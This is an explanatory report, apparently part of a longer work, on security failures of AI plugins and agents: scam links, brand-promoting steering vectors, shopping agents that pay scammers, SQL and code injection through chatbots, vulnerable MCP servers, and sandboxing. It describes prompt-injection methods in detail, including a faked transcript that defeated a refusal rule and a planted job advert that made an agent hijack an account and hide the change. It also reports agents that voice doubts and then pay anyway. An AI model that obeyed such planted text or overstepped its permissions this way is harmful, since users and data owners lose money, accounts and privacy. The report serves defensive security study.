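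*SafeSearch* covers more models but also a wider range of problems, including misinformation and hidden instructions in web pages. It ran 300 tests on 17 models. In one setup, the worst model gave unsafe answers to 90.5% of the attacks, and reminding models to be careful did not reliably help.

Such links have already cost people money. Luo and colleagues mention a software developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT Search. The code sent him to a fake website for a cryptocurrency service, where he gave away the private key to his funds.

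Models also invent links even when no attacker is involved. A model generates a web address as it does other text, by predicting a likely continuation, so the address can look right and lead nowhere. The broken links to the Tira beauty shop in the 2023 plugin audit were probably invented this way. A broken link does little harm until somebody registers the address and puts a scam there.

### Add-ons that promote a brand

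Commercial manipulation can be subtler than a fake link. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) showed how an add-on can make a model favour one company's products. The add-on is a steering vector, a file of numbers that software adds to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. People share such files for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Unlike a plugin that the model calls as a tool, a steering vector affects the calculations that produce each word, and it has no tool description or reply to inspect.

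The researchers' add-on made models better at refusing dangerous requests, as advertised, but it also contained a second set of numbers that made them promote a brand. A small program examined the model's internal state during each answer and chose which set to apply, so the model refused dangerous requests and promoted the brand when asked about shopping.

They tested it on five fairly small models with six brands, using neutral questions from consumers. With the add-on, one of Meta's Llama models mentioned Coca-Cola in 98% of its answers, up from 27%, and Mercedes in 96%, up from 9%. Across all the models and brands, the increase ranged from 18 to 87 percentage points. Most of the answers that mentioned the brand were positive about it.

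The add-on's useful function helps hide its malicious behavior. One Mistral model refused 16% of dangerous requests without the add-on and 100% with it, so a user who tested the advertised feature would have been impressed. None of the eight software libraries that Yan and colleagues examined used digital signatures to show who had made a file.

An ordinary travel plugin can't change a model's calculations, but it can supply the hotel descriptions that the model reads. Steering vectors, which do change those calculations, can't be used against ChatGPT or Claude because users can't load steering vector files into them.

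### Agents that pay by themselves

In the flight example, a person still enters the card number. Some agents can now complete the purchase themselves, so that person loses the last chance to notice a strange web address.

*ScamWorld*, published in November 2026, tested such agents on rebuilt copies of 363 scam websites that victims or authorities had reported, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as booking a rental, and the test recorded whether they completed the harmful final step. GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 11% of the sites, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 18%, Kimi K3 on 23% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35%. Several of the six models tested were their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, so these results may not hold for the strongest models.

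The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. A fake login page may therefore work better on a person than on an agent, while the $149 fare might work on both.

In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent was booking a rental that required a $150 deposit to a private individual, and according to the website, the deposit would not count towards the rent. The agent questioned the payment and then made it. Another paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus.

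Deceived agents that explained why they had gone ahead despite their doubts usually cited the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any fee below it. A user who authorises an agent to spend up to $250 on a flight has not agreed to buy from an unknown seller, but an agent could read the instruction that way.

When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents recognised 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. Adding a sentence to the user's request to warn that some websites may be scams reduced the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the three models tested with it, but made those agents slightly less likely to complete tasks on legitimate sites. Few agents investigated on their own initiative. When the researchers told two of the models that they could consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

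In one respect, the tests were easier than a well-made fake airline site would be. Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a clear warning sign before the final step, and they had to add the sign themselves on about half of the sites. A page that sells the $149 ticket might have no warning sign except its address. The researchers didn't test people, so it isn't known whether people would have done better.

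Scammers can combine a false offer with prompt injection. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested four shopping-agent configurations on web content that contained hidden malicious instructions. In 3,168 runs, the agents did not reliably resist any of the attackers' goals.

An agent can also lose money to a real company that delivers what it sells. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulates 20 kinds of fraud and error, based on records of actual payments by agents. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but takes more than it should. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI and tested their own detection software, so they had no obvious reason to publish poor results. The software flagged only 3% of the cases in which a seller charged 15% to 70% more than its quoted price. It flagged 6.5% of honest transactions, so it was no better than chance at catching overcharging.

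An overcharge is hard to detect because honest prices also change. In the simulation, 14.6% of honest purchases cost at least 15% more than the quote. If a travel seller added 15% to the $212 fare, the user would pay about $244, which is close to the most expensive of the three real fares and would look like a normal price change.

These payments were mostly tiny fees for online services, with a median of $0.007. Having a person review one would cost about $1, or 143 times the median payment, so nobody would do it routinely. For a $149 flight, the same review would cost less than 1% of the price, so asking a person to confirm the purchase is much easier to justify.

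## How does a plain-language request become an SQL injection?

A false fare or a scam link harms the plugin's user. When a plugin connects a model to a database, an attack can also harm the company that owns the data, and the attacker may need only the chat window on the company's website.

### Fixed queries and open questions

In a classic SQL injection, such as the earlier one on a fare-search site, the programmer has already written most of the command and left a gap for the user's input. The usual fix is a parameterised query, in which the program puts a placeholder in the gap and sends the city separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the city, so it treats any SQL a visitor types into the box as a city name.

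Placeholders protect a website because the programmer knows in advance which queries it will need. But people connect models to databases to answer questions nobody predicted, such as which routes lost passengers last winter but not the winter before. The model has to write a new command each time, and a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a command. An attacker can therefore ask for a harmful query in English, without having to break out of a gap in an existing query, and the model may write it in correct SQL.

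Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out that a conventional application that ran any SQL its users supplied would be considered vulnerable to SQL injection. Many database plugins do this on purpose. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) adds that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the weakness itself.

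Developers can keep parameterised queries if they give up some flexibility. DuckDB MCP's *Creating Custom Tools* explains how to offer the model a named operation, such as looking up a user, that runs a fixed query and takes a whole number as its only input. The model chooses the number but can't alter the query. ScyllaDB's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes a similar arrangement, along with a riskier kind of parameter that the software pastes into the command before the database prepares it. The documentation reserves this kind for when something like a table name has to vary. The drawback of fixed queries, according to *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), is that developers must predict all the data that future tasks will need.

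A plugin can be open to SQL injection even if it accepts only part of a query. In one scenario from OWASP's 2023 list, a plugin has its own query but accepts a raw WHERE clause, the part that specifies which rows to return, as an "advanced filter". The developer may have expected conditions such as a price below $200, but the clause can also contain a condition that is true of every row, or a further query on another table. OWASP recommends separate inputs with checks on type and range, so that a maximum price could only be a number. If a plugin can't work that way, OWASP suggests adding a second layer that parses and checks each request.

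### A chatbot for a job board

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested what happens when the model writes the whole query. They ran the experiments in 2023, using version 0.0.189 of LangChain and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their test website was a job board with a chatbot, and its database had one table of users and one of job postings. An ordinary question goes through these steps:

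1. A user named Alice asks for the five highest-paying jobs in London.
2. LangChain puts her question into a prompt that describes the database's tables and ends with a form to complete. The form has spaces for an SQL query, its result and an answer.
3. The model writes the query. LangChain stops it there, because otherwise it would make up the result as well.
4. LangChain runs the query on the database and adds the result to the form.
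5. The model reads the result and writes an answer for Alice.

Between steps 3 and 4, no program checks whether Alice should be allowed to run that query. The researchers deliberately let the chatbot's database connection read and change every table, so that the model would be the only safeguard.

The researchers tested two kinds of chatbot and repeated each attack 30 times. LangChain's "SQL chain" runs one query per question, as above, while its "SQL agent" can run several.

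With LangChain's standard prompt, the attacker could make malicious requests directly. The chatbot deleted the users table when given the SQL command to do so. It also changed another user's phone number and listed everyone's details when asked in plain English.

Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt. One rule limited the model to reading data and required it to write "REFUSE" if anyone asked for a change. This stopped a message that told the model to ignore its instructions, but not one that included a made-up record of the chatbot carrying out the forbidden command, followed by the same request. The model continued the pattern and deleted the table.

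Under another rule, users could see only their own data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a row whose user number was both 1 and 2, so the query returned nothing. But the model dropped the restriction when the attacker claimed to be user 2.

All five attacks succeeded in every attempt against both kinds of chatbot. A longer list of rules might have stopped these particular messages, but the researchers knew of no way to write a prompt that is provably safe against every message.

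### Instructions stored in the database

An attacker can also give the model instructions without using the chatbot. On a job board, anyone can post an advertisement, and its description goes into the database. Pedro and colleagues posted one that instructed the model to say there were no jobs. When another user later asked the chatbot to describe the available jobs, LangChain added the planted description to the form along with the genuine ones, and the model treated it as an instruction.

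The SQL chain always told the user that there were no jobs. The agent did so in 60% of attempts, and in the rest it either left out the planted advertisement or listed it with the others.

Parameterised queries don't prevent this. The website could use one to save the advertisement correctly, and the database would later return the same text to the model.

A second planted advertisement, designed to hijack someone's account, succeeded every time against the agent. When a user asked about job descriptions, the agent read the advertisement and replaced a different user's email address with the attacker's. It then reran the original query and answered the question, leaving out the malicious advertisement as instructed. The person who asked saw a normal answer, and the account's owner wasn't involved. The SQL chain was immune only because the attack needs more than one query.

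Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six more models, rewriting their messages where necessary. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the agent. Every attack worked on the other four, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, except the account hijack on GPT-4. In the hijack, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the email address, but then mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the change. The researchers thought these two models had struggled with complicated instructions rather than recognised an attack. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and required more elaborate messages.

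### Newer models

Newer models still put planted SQL into their queries. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid SQL in places where an outsider's text might end up, such as table cells and column comments. They tried 25 versions of the attack on each of four models, all running in the same agent software.

| Model or service | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% |
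| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% |
| Google's BigQuery agent | 24% |
| Databricks' Genie Code | 0% |

The last two rows cover commercial services, which the researchers tested in May 2026. Databricks' agent blocked most attempts to hijack it and often cited the policy it had to follow.

With 25 versions, each success adds four percentage points, so GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by a single test. "Success" also covers any unauthorised effect, even one limited to a single reply, whereas the job-board attacks deleted tables and changed accounts. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether models have improved since 2023, but they do show that choosing a newer model hasn't solved the problem.

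### Four defences

Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an existing online bookshop and tested four defences on it. The shop's database held about 212,000 books and two million reviews, and they planted their malicious text in a review.

The simplest defence is to give the chatbot a read-only database account, separate from the one the rest of the website uses. The database then rejects any change, whatever the model writes.

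Query rewriting limits what the chatbot can read. Before the model's query runs, an ordinary program replaces each protected table in it with a version that contains only the current user's rows. An attacker who asks for every email address in the users table gets only their own. The developer has to specify which tables need protection and which rows each user may see.

Preloading has a similar effect. The software puts the user's own data into the prompt at the start, so the chatbot doesn't have to query the users table during the conversation.

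The fourth defence is a second model that has no access to the database. It reads the results of each query and stops the process if they seem to contain instructions.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Deleting tables, changing records, hijacking an account | Reading other people's data, false answers | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | Reading other people's data | Changes to data, false answers | 1.87 milliseconds per query on average |
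| Preloading | Reading other people's data | Changes to data, false answers | 0.7 milliseconds, plus a longer and more expensive prompt |
| Second model | False answers, hijacking an account | Harmful requests typed into the chat, planted text that also fools the checker | 0.35 to 0.51 seconds per question |

Together, a read-only account, query rewriting and the second model stopped all seven attacks. The first two are much more dependable because they don't rely on a model's judgement. Only the second model stopped the false answer, and an attacker can write text that deceives both models. Pedro and colleagues didn't report how often the second model blocked harmless reviews. It made questions take 8% to 20% longer to answer, which a customer might not notice.

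*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes another way to deal with planted text. The model writes a program that fetches and analyses the data but never reads the data, so a malicious review can't influence the model. This works for a chart of monthly sales, but not for a question about what customers think of a book, which requires reading the reviews. The user's own request can still mislead the model.

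Even a correct check on each query can miss a leak that takes several queries. In an example from *Data Agents Under Attack*, an analyst is allowed to see tax totals but not individual records. The analyst asks for the total for all regions, then for all regions except the North, which has only one taxpayer. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 16% to 44% of tests, depending on the model.

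### Flaws in published database plugins

The job-board attacks worked because the model was the only safeguard. Many published MCP servers have a safeguard of their own, usually a "read-only" mode, but researchers have found ordinary programming mistakes that let an attacker get around it.

Anthropic's reference server for the widely used database program PostgreSQL, meant to show other developers how to build their own, was vulnerable to SQL injection. It ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which PostgreSQL refuses to change any data. But the server accepted several commands in one message, so a query could end the transaction and then delete every table.

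Datadog Security Labs wrote a fix using prepared statements, the database feature on which parameterised queries depend. A prepared statement can contain only one command, so this part of the usual defence against SQL injection helps even when the model writes the whole query. A database account with few permissions would also have prevented the deletion, but it would not have stopped every attack. An attacker could still have changed a setting on a shared connection so that other users' queries failed if they took longer than a millisecond.

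Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database program, had the classic flaw of running unchecked input as part of a command. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* shows how this could lead to prompt injection. A customer sends a support ticket containing SQL that creates a second ticket already marked "open". The second ticket contains instructions for the model, and because it is open, it skips the safety check on pending tickets. When a support agent works through the open tickets, it emails the customer list to the attacker. Trend Micro's suggested fix lets the model send values separately from the command but doesn't force it to. The fix therefore also rejects any query that contains a semicolon, the character that separates commands.

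Other servers inspected the query but not thoroughly enough. In a review of about 300 official MCP servers, Akamai found that the one for Apache Doris checked only the first part of the query and didn't check the database name it added to the front. The server for Apache Pinot accepted anything that began with SELECT, SQL's command for reading data, and required no login over the network. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, ExecuteAutomation's database server also relied on checking the first word, although a second command could follow. Sawicki reports in *CVE-2026-48774* that a read-only tool in ProxySQL also let a harmful command through after a harmless one.

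A list of forbidden commands can fail because it is incomplete. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, describes such a gap in its own PostgreSQL server. The gap might have allowed an outsider's text to change data in read-only mode. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a way to bypass the same server's read-only mode and run commands on the computer hosting the database. Forkast reported a gap in Postgres MCP Pro involving functions that read files on the database's computer. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) lists an injection flaw in another SQLite server.

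| Server | Was it fixed? |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL reference server | In the source code on May 29, 2025, but not in the published package as of August 2025 |
| SQLite reference server | No, and Anthropic planned no fix |
| Apache Doris | Yes, on December 30, 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | Partly: an optional login from October 2025, but the SQL flaw remained |
| AWS PostgreSQL server | Yes, in version 1.1.7 |
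| sqlite-mcp | In the source code, but not in the published package as of May 2026 |
| Postgres MCP Pro | Not when Forkast reported the flaw |

A fix in the source code doesn't help people who install the published package. An outside researcher reported the PostgreSQL flaw eight days after the server's release in November 2024. Anthropic took six months to correct the code and archived the project the same day it made the correction. In August 2025 the unfixed package still had about 21,000 downloads a week, although Zed Industries had offered a corrected copy since April.

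Anthropic told Trend Micro that the SQLite server was an archived demonstration and so out of scope. Anthropic had clearly labelled the code as unsuitable for real use. But developers had copied the project more than 5,000 times, and fixing the original would not have changed those copies.

These cases are probably not rare. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) reports that the security researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 database servers in July 2026, including MariaDB's official one. Vivek's company sells a hosted alternative.

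AWS calls a database account with minimal permissions the strongest control, which agrees with Pedro and colleagues' results, but developers of database plugins often recommend broader permissions. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public database servers and found that 81.5% requested more database permissions than their code appeared to use. The true share may be lower, because the comparison leaves out queries created while the server is running, which make up most of the SQL in a general-purpose query tool. The excess is clearer among the 47 servers that requested full control of the database, 31 of which contained only commands to read data and add new rows.

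Reusing an existing login is easier than setting up a separate account for each server, which takes work on both the server and the database. Ma and colleagues therefore built software that monitors each server's outgoing queries and blocks those the server doesn't need for its job. It added an average of 28 microseconds per query, but it classifies a query by its first keyword, so it might miss a harmful command placed after a harmless one, as ExecuteAutomation's check did.

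An account's permissions can also determine whether an attack stays inside the database. Attackers could use the AWS flaw to run commands on the host computer only if the plugin's account was a superuser or had a specific permission to run programs.

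## How does a plugin let an attacker run code?

Unlike AWS's PostgreSQL server, some plugins can run commands on a computer without a flaw, because they are designed to run programs. The model writes a program to answer a question and the plugin runs it, so anyone who can influence what the model writes may be able to control what the computer does.

### A calculator and a chart

Early language models were bad at arithmetic, so LangChain included a calculator chain. If a user asked for 17% of 2,340, LangChain prompted the model to write Python code for the calculation, ran the code and used the result in its answer. It didn't check that the code contained only arithmetic. Python can also read files, start other programs and open network connections, so a user could ask for a "calculation" that read the server's files. This flaw is CVE-2023-29374 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software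 flaws.

Vanna.AI, a Python library for asking a database questions in English, had the same flaw in a less obvious place, its charting feature. After running a query, Vanna by default prompted the model to write code to chart the results, then ran that code unchecked. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), by the security company JFrog, describes the flaw, now listed as CVE-2024-5565. JFrog's researchers had examined Vanna because they expected to find SQL injection.

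Vanna prompted the model first for an SQL query and then for chart code, and the researchers' instruction had to get through the first request to reach the second. When they told the model that its earlier instructions were a joke and that it should laugh, it did, and the database rejected the reply because it wasn't valid SQL. They then asked for a query that only returned a sentence of text. Vanna copied this query into its request for chart code, and the sentence instructed the model to start its answer with an extra line of Python. The line listed the files in the current folder, but it could have been any command.

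A read-only database account would not have stopped this attack, because the query changed nothing in the database and the harmful code ran in Vanna's own program, with that program's access to files and the network. Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a guide to making an installation safer.

### From the chat box to a dangerous function

The researcher Tong Liu found the Vanna flaw independently. He and his colleagues had built LLMSmith, a program that looks for such flaws in frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build apps on top of models. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, explain that it works backwards:

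1. LLMSmith starts from a function that runs code or system commands, such as Python's `exec` or `eval`.
2. It searches the framework's files for that function's name and analyses only the files that contain it.
3. It finds the functions that call the dangerous one, and then the functions that call those.
4. It stops at a public function, which app developers use directly and which accepts outside input.

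LLMSmith finds call chains, such as one in LangChain that starts with a function for asking questions about a table of data and ends with `exec`. It traces which function calls which, but not what data passes between them, so a person has to check whether an attacker's text could reach the end of the chain.

Starting from the dangerous function call and working backward keeps the search small. PyCG, an existing tool that tries to map a whole project, had produced nothing for LangChain's roughly 1,600 Python files after more than a day. Most of the call chains LLMSmith found were short, averaging two to six functions depending on the framework.

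The researchers examined 11 frameworks and found 20 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every framework except Auto-GPT. Nineteen let an attacker run code, and the other let an attacker read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 by sending an ordinary message to an app built on the framework. Thirteen of the researchers' findings received CVE numbers. After LlamaIndex's developers fixed one flaw, the researchers got around the fix through another library that the code could still use.

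A flaw in a framework does harm only if someone builds an app that exposes it, so Liu and colleagues also tested 51 public apps, 24 with published source code and 27 without. They first checked whether each app ran code at all, because a model may make up plausible output for a program it never ran. To do this, they asked for something a model can't work out alone, such as the hash of a random string (a long number calculated from the text). If the app passed, they tried to list the server's files, then contact an outside computer from the server, and finally take remote control of it.

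| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
| Researchers ran code on the server | 16 |
| Researchers carried out an SQL injection | 1 |
| App was broken | 13 |
| App could not run code | 10 |
| App restricted what users could ask | 3 |
| App ran code in the user's browser instead | 2 |
| Other or unknown reason for failure | 6 |

In 14 of the 16 apps, the researchers could take lasting control of the server, and in four they could get full administrator rights. Seven apps ran harmful code in response to a plain request. Another seven did so after the researchers used prompts to bypass the model's restrictions. For the last two, the researchers had to bypass limits on the code itself.

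The researchers exploited a third of the 51 apps they tested, but they had looked for apps that were likely to be vulnerable, so that rate may not apply to all apps built on models. However, 23 of the 51 were broken or couldn't run code, and the researchers exploited 17 of the other 28, or 61%. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 apps with published source code but only three of the 27 without it, partly because the researchers often had to guess whether a closed app used a vulnerable framework.

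An attacker who can run code on a shared server can also endanger the app's other users. Liu and colleagues changed the source file in a private copy of one app so that it recorded the API key each user typed in. The app otherwise worked normally, so users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Is the model the cause?

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,888 published vulnerabilities from 230 open-source AI projects by their connection to language models. Five researchers examined the vulnerabilities by hand. Only 41, or 1.4%, required a language model to act during the attack. Another 75 were in software connected with language models, but an attacker could exploit them without involving the model. The remaining 2,772 had nothing to do with language models.

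An attacker could build a model file that ran code as soon as someone loaded it with Transformers, a popular library from Hugging Face. This flaw doesn't count as specific to language models, because the code ran before the model produced any text, and programmers knew about unsafe file loading long before language models existed.

The researchers' dataset, LiLCVE, groups the 41 flaws by what happens to the model's output. The researchers also tested how well 20 combinations of AI agent and model could repair the flaws.

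| What the software does with the model's output | Flaws | Example | Most that one combination repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code | 20 | LangChain's calculator | 15 |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | LlamaIndex | 2 |
| Uses it to choose or fill in a tool call | 7 | The MCP server mcp-markdownify-server | 2 |
| Displays it as part of a web page | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface | 1 |
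| Parses it into another format or passes it on | 3 | vLLM, software for running models | 3 |

Displaying a model's output can let an attacker run code, because a web page can contain scripts that the browser runs. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount an attack by Rehberger on DeepSeek's chat site, in which he had the model decode a string that looked like nonsense. The decoded text was a script, and the site displayed it without making it safe, so the browser ran the script, which could then read the user's login token.

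Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% were rated "critical", the highest severity. This is probably largely because nearly half let the model's output run as code, and code execution tends to get a high rating whether or not a model is involved.

The 1.4% doesn't measure the danger to users either. Ma and colleagues excluded cases with too little evidence, and a flaw in LangChain counts once no matter how many apps inherit it. If a company carelessly connects a model to its own private tools, the resulting flaw may never appear in a public database.

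Even in the 41 cases, the model was only part of the cause. The calculator attack required the model to write the attacker's code and a program to run it. Developers can change how their program handles the model's output, even though they can't guarantee what the model will write.

AI agents often fail at that repair. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked several versions of the attack and left the software working. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate on the 75 that didn't need a model. The best combination, the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. More capable models have come out since and may do better.

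The agents' most common mistake was writing a patch that kept the software working but blocked only part of the attack. ChuanhuChatGPT, for example, displayed web-page code from the model without removing scripts. An agent added a cleaning step to the normal route for messages, but messages already in the right format skipped it. The developers' own patch cleaned every message just before display, whichever route it had taken.

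### One careless app, seven models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested the model's influence more directly by keeping an app the same and changing the model. Their app, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts, and its model has a single tool that opens any web address it receives. The computer that runs the app also runs an administrative service that holds users' details and can delete accounts. The service accepts connections only from that computer, so an outsider can't reach it, but the model's tool can.

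In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. The attacker uses the server's position inside the network without running any code of their own. In TicketOracle, this is enough to delete someone's account.

In four of the five scenarios, the attacker typed the request into the chat. One request checked which programs were listening for connections on the computer, one fetched the list of users, and one deleted data. The fourth used an address that carried out an action but returned an empty reply, so the attacker couldn't see the result. In the fifth scenario, the attacker hid the instruction in a concert review, and it took effect when another user asked about the concert. The researchers ran ten trials of each scenario on each model in April 2026.

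| Model | Successful chat attacks, out of 40 | Successful planted reviews, out of 10 | Planted reviews after the researchers added rules to the prompt, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

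The app itself had no protection against the chat attacks, so the models alone accounted for the range in totals from 0 to 40. A model's total can obscure large differences between scenarios. For example, GPT-oss made the forbidden deletion in all ten trials but never gave away the list of users.

The ten trials of each scenario took place in one conversation, so they weren't independent. As Claude Opus 4.6 received the same request repeatedly, its refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words. A model that complied once may also have been more likely to comply again.

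The researchers then added rules to the prompt, with a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others. This stopped every chat attack on every model. The planted concert review stopped working on GPT-oss but worked more often on Llama. The results with and without the rules aren't fully comparable, because the researchers also changed the review to include a false statement that the administrative address was now on the permitted list. That change may explain the increase on Llama.

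Putting the list in the program instead of the prompt would avoid this problem. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only a concert's identifier, which the program would check and use to build the address. They didn't test this design, but a model that can't supply an address can't send the tool to the administrative service, even if it is tricked. They also recommend that administrative services require a login even for requests from the computer they run on.

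Large organisations have made similar mistakes. In October 2026, the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin said that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city had all fixed the same request-forgery flaw in their MCP servers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*).

### Commands on the user's own computer

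An attacker on the internet usually can't connect to an MCP server on someone's laptop, but text the attacker wrote can still reach it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an example from the security company Snyk, in which aws-mcp-server, a plugin that runs commands for managing Amazon's cloud, passed the model's text to the command line without checking it for extra commands.

An attacker hides an instruction in a file in a software project. A programmer refers to that file while working with a coding assistant and asks it to list the company's storage folders. The model writes the correct command but adds the attacker's command to the end, and the plugin runs both with the programmer's permissions. The attacker might also be able to use any Amazon account the plugin can access.

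The MCP client, the part of a platform that connects to MCP servers, can have flaws too. Windsurf, a program for writing code with AI, keeps its list of MCP servers in a file that its agent can edit. The company OX Security built a website offering a prompt for users to copy. The site showed people a normal page but gave Windsurf hidden instructions. Windsurf then added a new server to the file without showing the user the change, and immediately ran the command in the new entry.

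OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user has to visit the site and copy the prompt. OX also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but found that attacks on them required further action by the user.

### Who should check the command?

The Windsurf attack ended in code execution because of how MCP starts local servers. Each entry in the configuration names a program to run and the options to give it. MCP's software kit starts the program, then exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output (stdio). If the program is not an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the program has run. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run any command.

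In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in MCP itself. The researchers found it in GPT Researcher, a tool that let developers set up their own local servers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They then looked for other products that let outsiders influence the configuration, and ran commands on six companies' live services.

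| Product | Its protection | How the researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Letta, a service for building agents | The settings page offered only remote servers | They altered the request, because Letta's own server still accepted local ones |
| LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows | None, since anyone could get a session without logging in | They sent their own configuration |
| Flowise, a similar tool | A list of permitted programs, with special characters removed | They used a permitted program that can start other programs |

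OX found 915 copies of LangFlow that anyone on the internet could reach. It reported the flaw on January 11, 2026, and received a direct acknowledgement on March 18. When OX published its report, only three of the ten affected products it listed were marked as patched.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* gave the number of servers at risk as 200,000 in its headline, but OX, which sells software that detects this problem, wrote "up to 200,000". OX's figure of 150 million downloads is even less informative, because most programs that contain the kit may never let a stranger choose the command.

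OX asked Anthropic to change the kit so that it would run only commands from a pre-approved list, or at least require developers to turn on a setting with "unsafe" in its name. Anthropic declined, saying the behaviour was expected and developers were responsible for checking input. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, bdtechtalks reports that LangChain and Microsoft also described the behaviour as intended. They wanted to keep the protocol flexible, and the makers of code editors added that users must decide which projects to trust.

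Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that its software development kit (SDK) doesn't try to protect the client and server from each other, because a malicious local server can already run any code once the user has started it. The policy warns that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to limit a local server's permissions has to do so separately.

The security company ARMO accepted OX's findings but objected to singling out MCP. For years, programmers have tolerated configuration files that start programs. Code editors can run tasks when someone opens a folder, and software packages can run scripts when someone installs them.

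The maintainers are right that a kit for starting local programs has to be able to run them. LangFlow's mistake was to let strangers choose which program to run, which would have been a mistake with any kit. OX's preferred repair is a list of permitted programs, but its own research showed that Flowise already had such a list, and one program on it could start any other. A safe list would have to specify the complete command, including its options, and even that wouldn't help if the approved program were itself a malicious plugin.

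The setting with "unsafe" in its name is easier to justify. A developer who had to type the word would be more likely to ask where the command came from, though the setting wouldn't block an attack. It would add almost no work for developers who never accept outside commands.

MCP received its largest revision on July 28. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, writes that the revision improved logins and made remote servers easier to run at scale, but left more of the security checks to developers. In August, Forkast still put the tension between MCP's design and its vulnerabilities at the centre of the debate about agents.

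### What a sandbox contains

With a sandbox, developers can accept that a model will sometimes write harmful code. The protection depends partly on where the sandbox's boundary is.

PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, sandboxed the model's code within Python by checking it for forbidden words and functions before running it. Liu and colleagues prompted the model to write code that reached the forbidden functions indirectly, through Python's built-in features. Another flaw let the code read and write files without escaping the sandbox.

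Auto-GPT, the only framework in which the researchers found no flaws, ran the model's code in a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. This stronger separation slowed Auto-GPT down, and other researchers had previously found that code could escape the container by overwriting the file that configured it.

The two apps that ran code in the user's browser avoided the danger to their servers, but the first visit can be very slow and many Python libraries don't work in a browser. Running code there is safest when the attacker is the person typing, who can then harm only their own browser. If the instruction came from a document the attacker planted, the code would run in the victim's browser and might be able to read whatever the page could.

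Developers can also rent a sandbox from a cloud service such as E2B, so that harmful code never runs on the app's own server. But the sandbox doesn't protect the data inside it. If a user uploads a customer list for analysis, the code must be able to read the list. It can send the list to someone else only if the sandbox has a network connection. OpenAI's original code interpreter had none, but Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's API, which was enough for an attacker to steal files.

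The results of the code leave the sandbox too, so harmful code could return a false total or a prompt injection that makes the model use another tool, such as one that sends email. TicketOracle didn't run any code from the model, so a code sandbox would not have prevented the account deletions.

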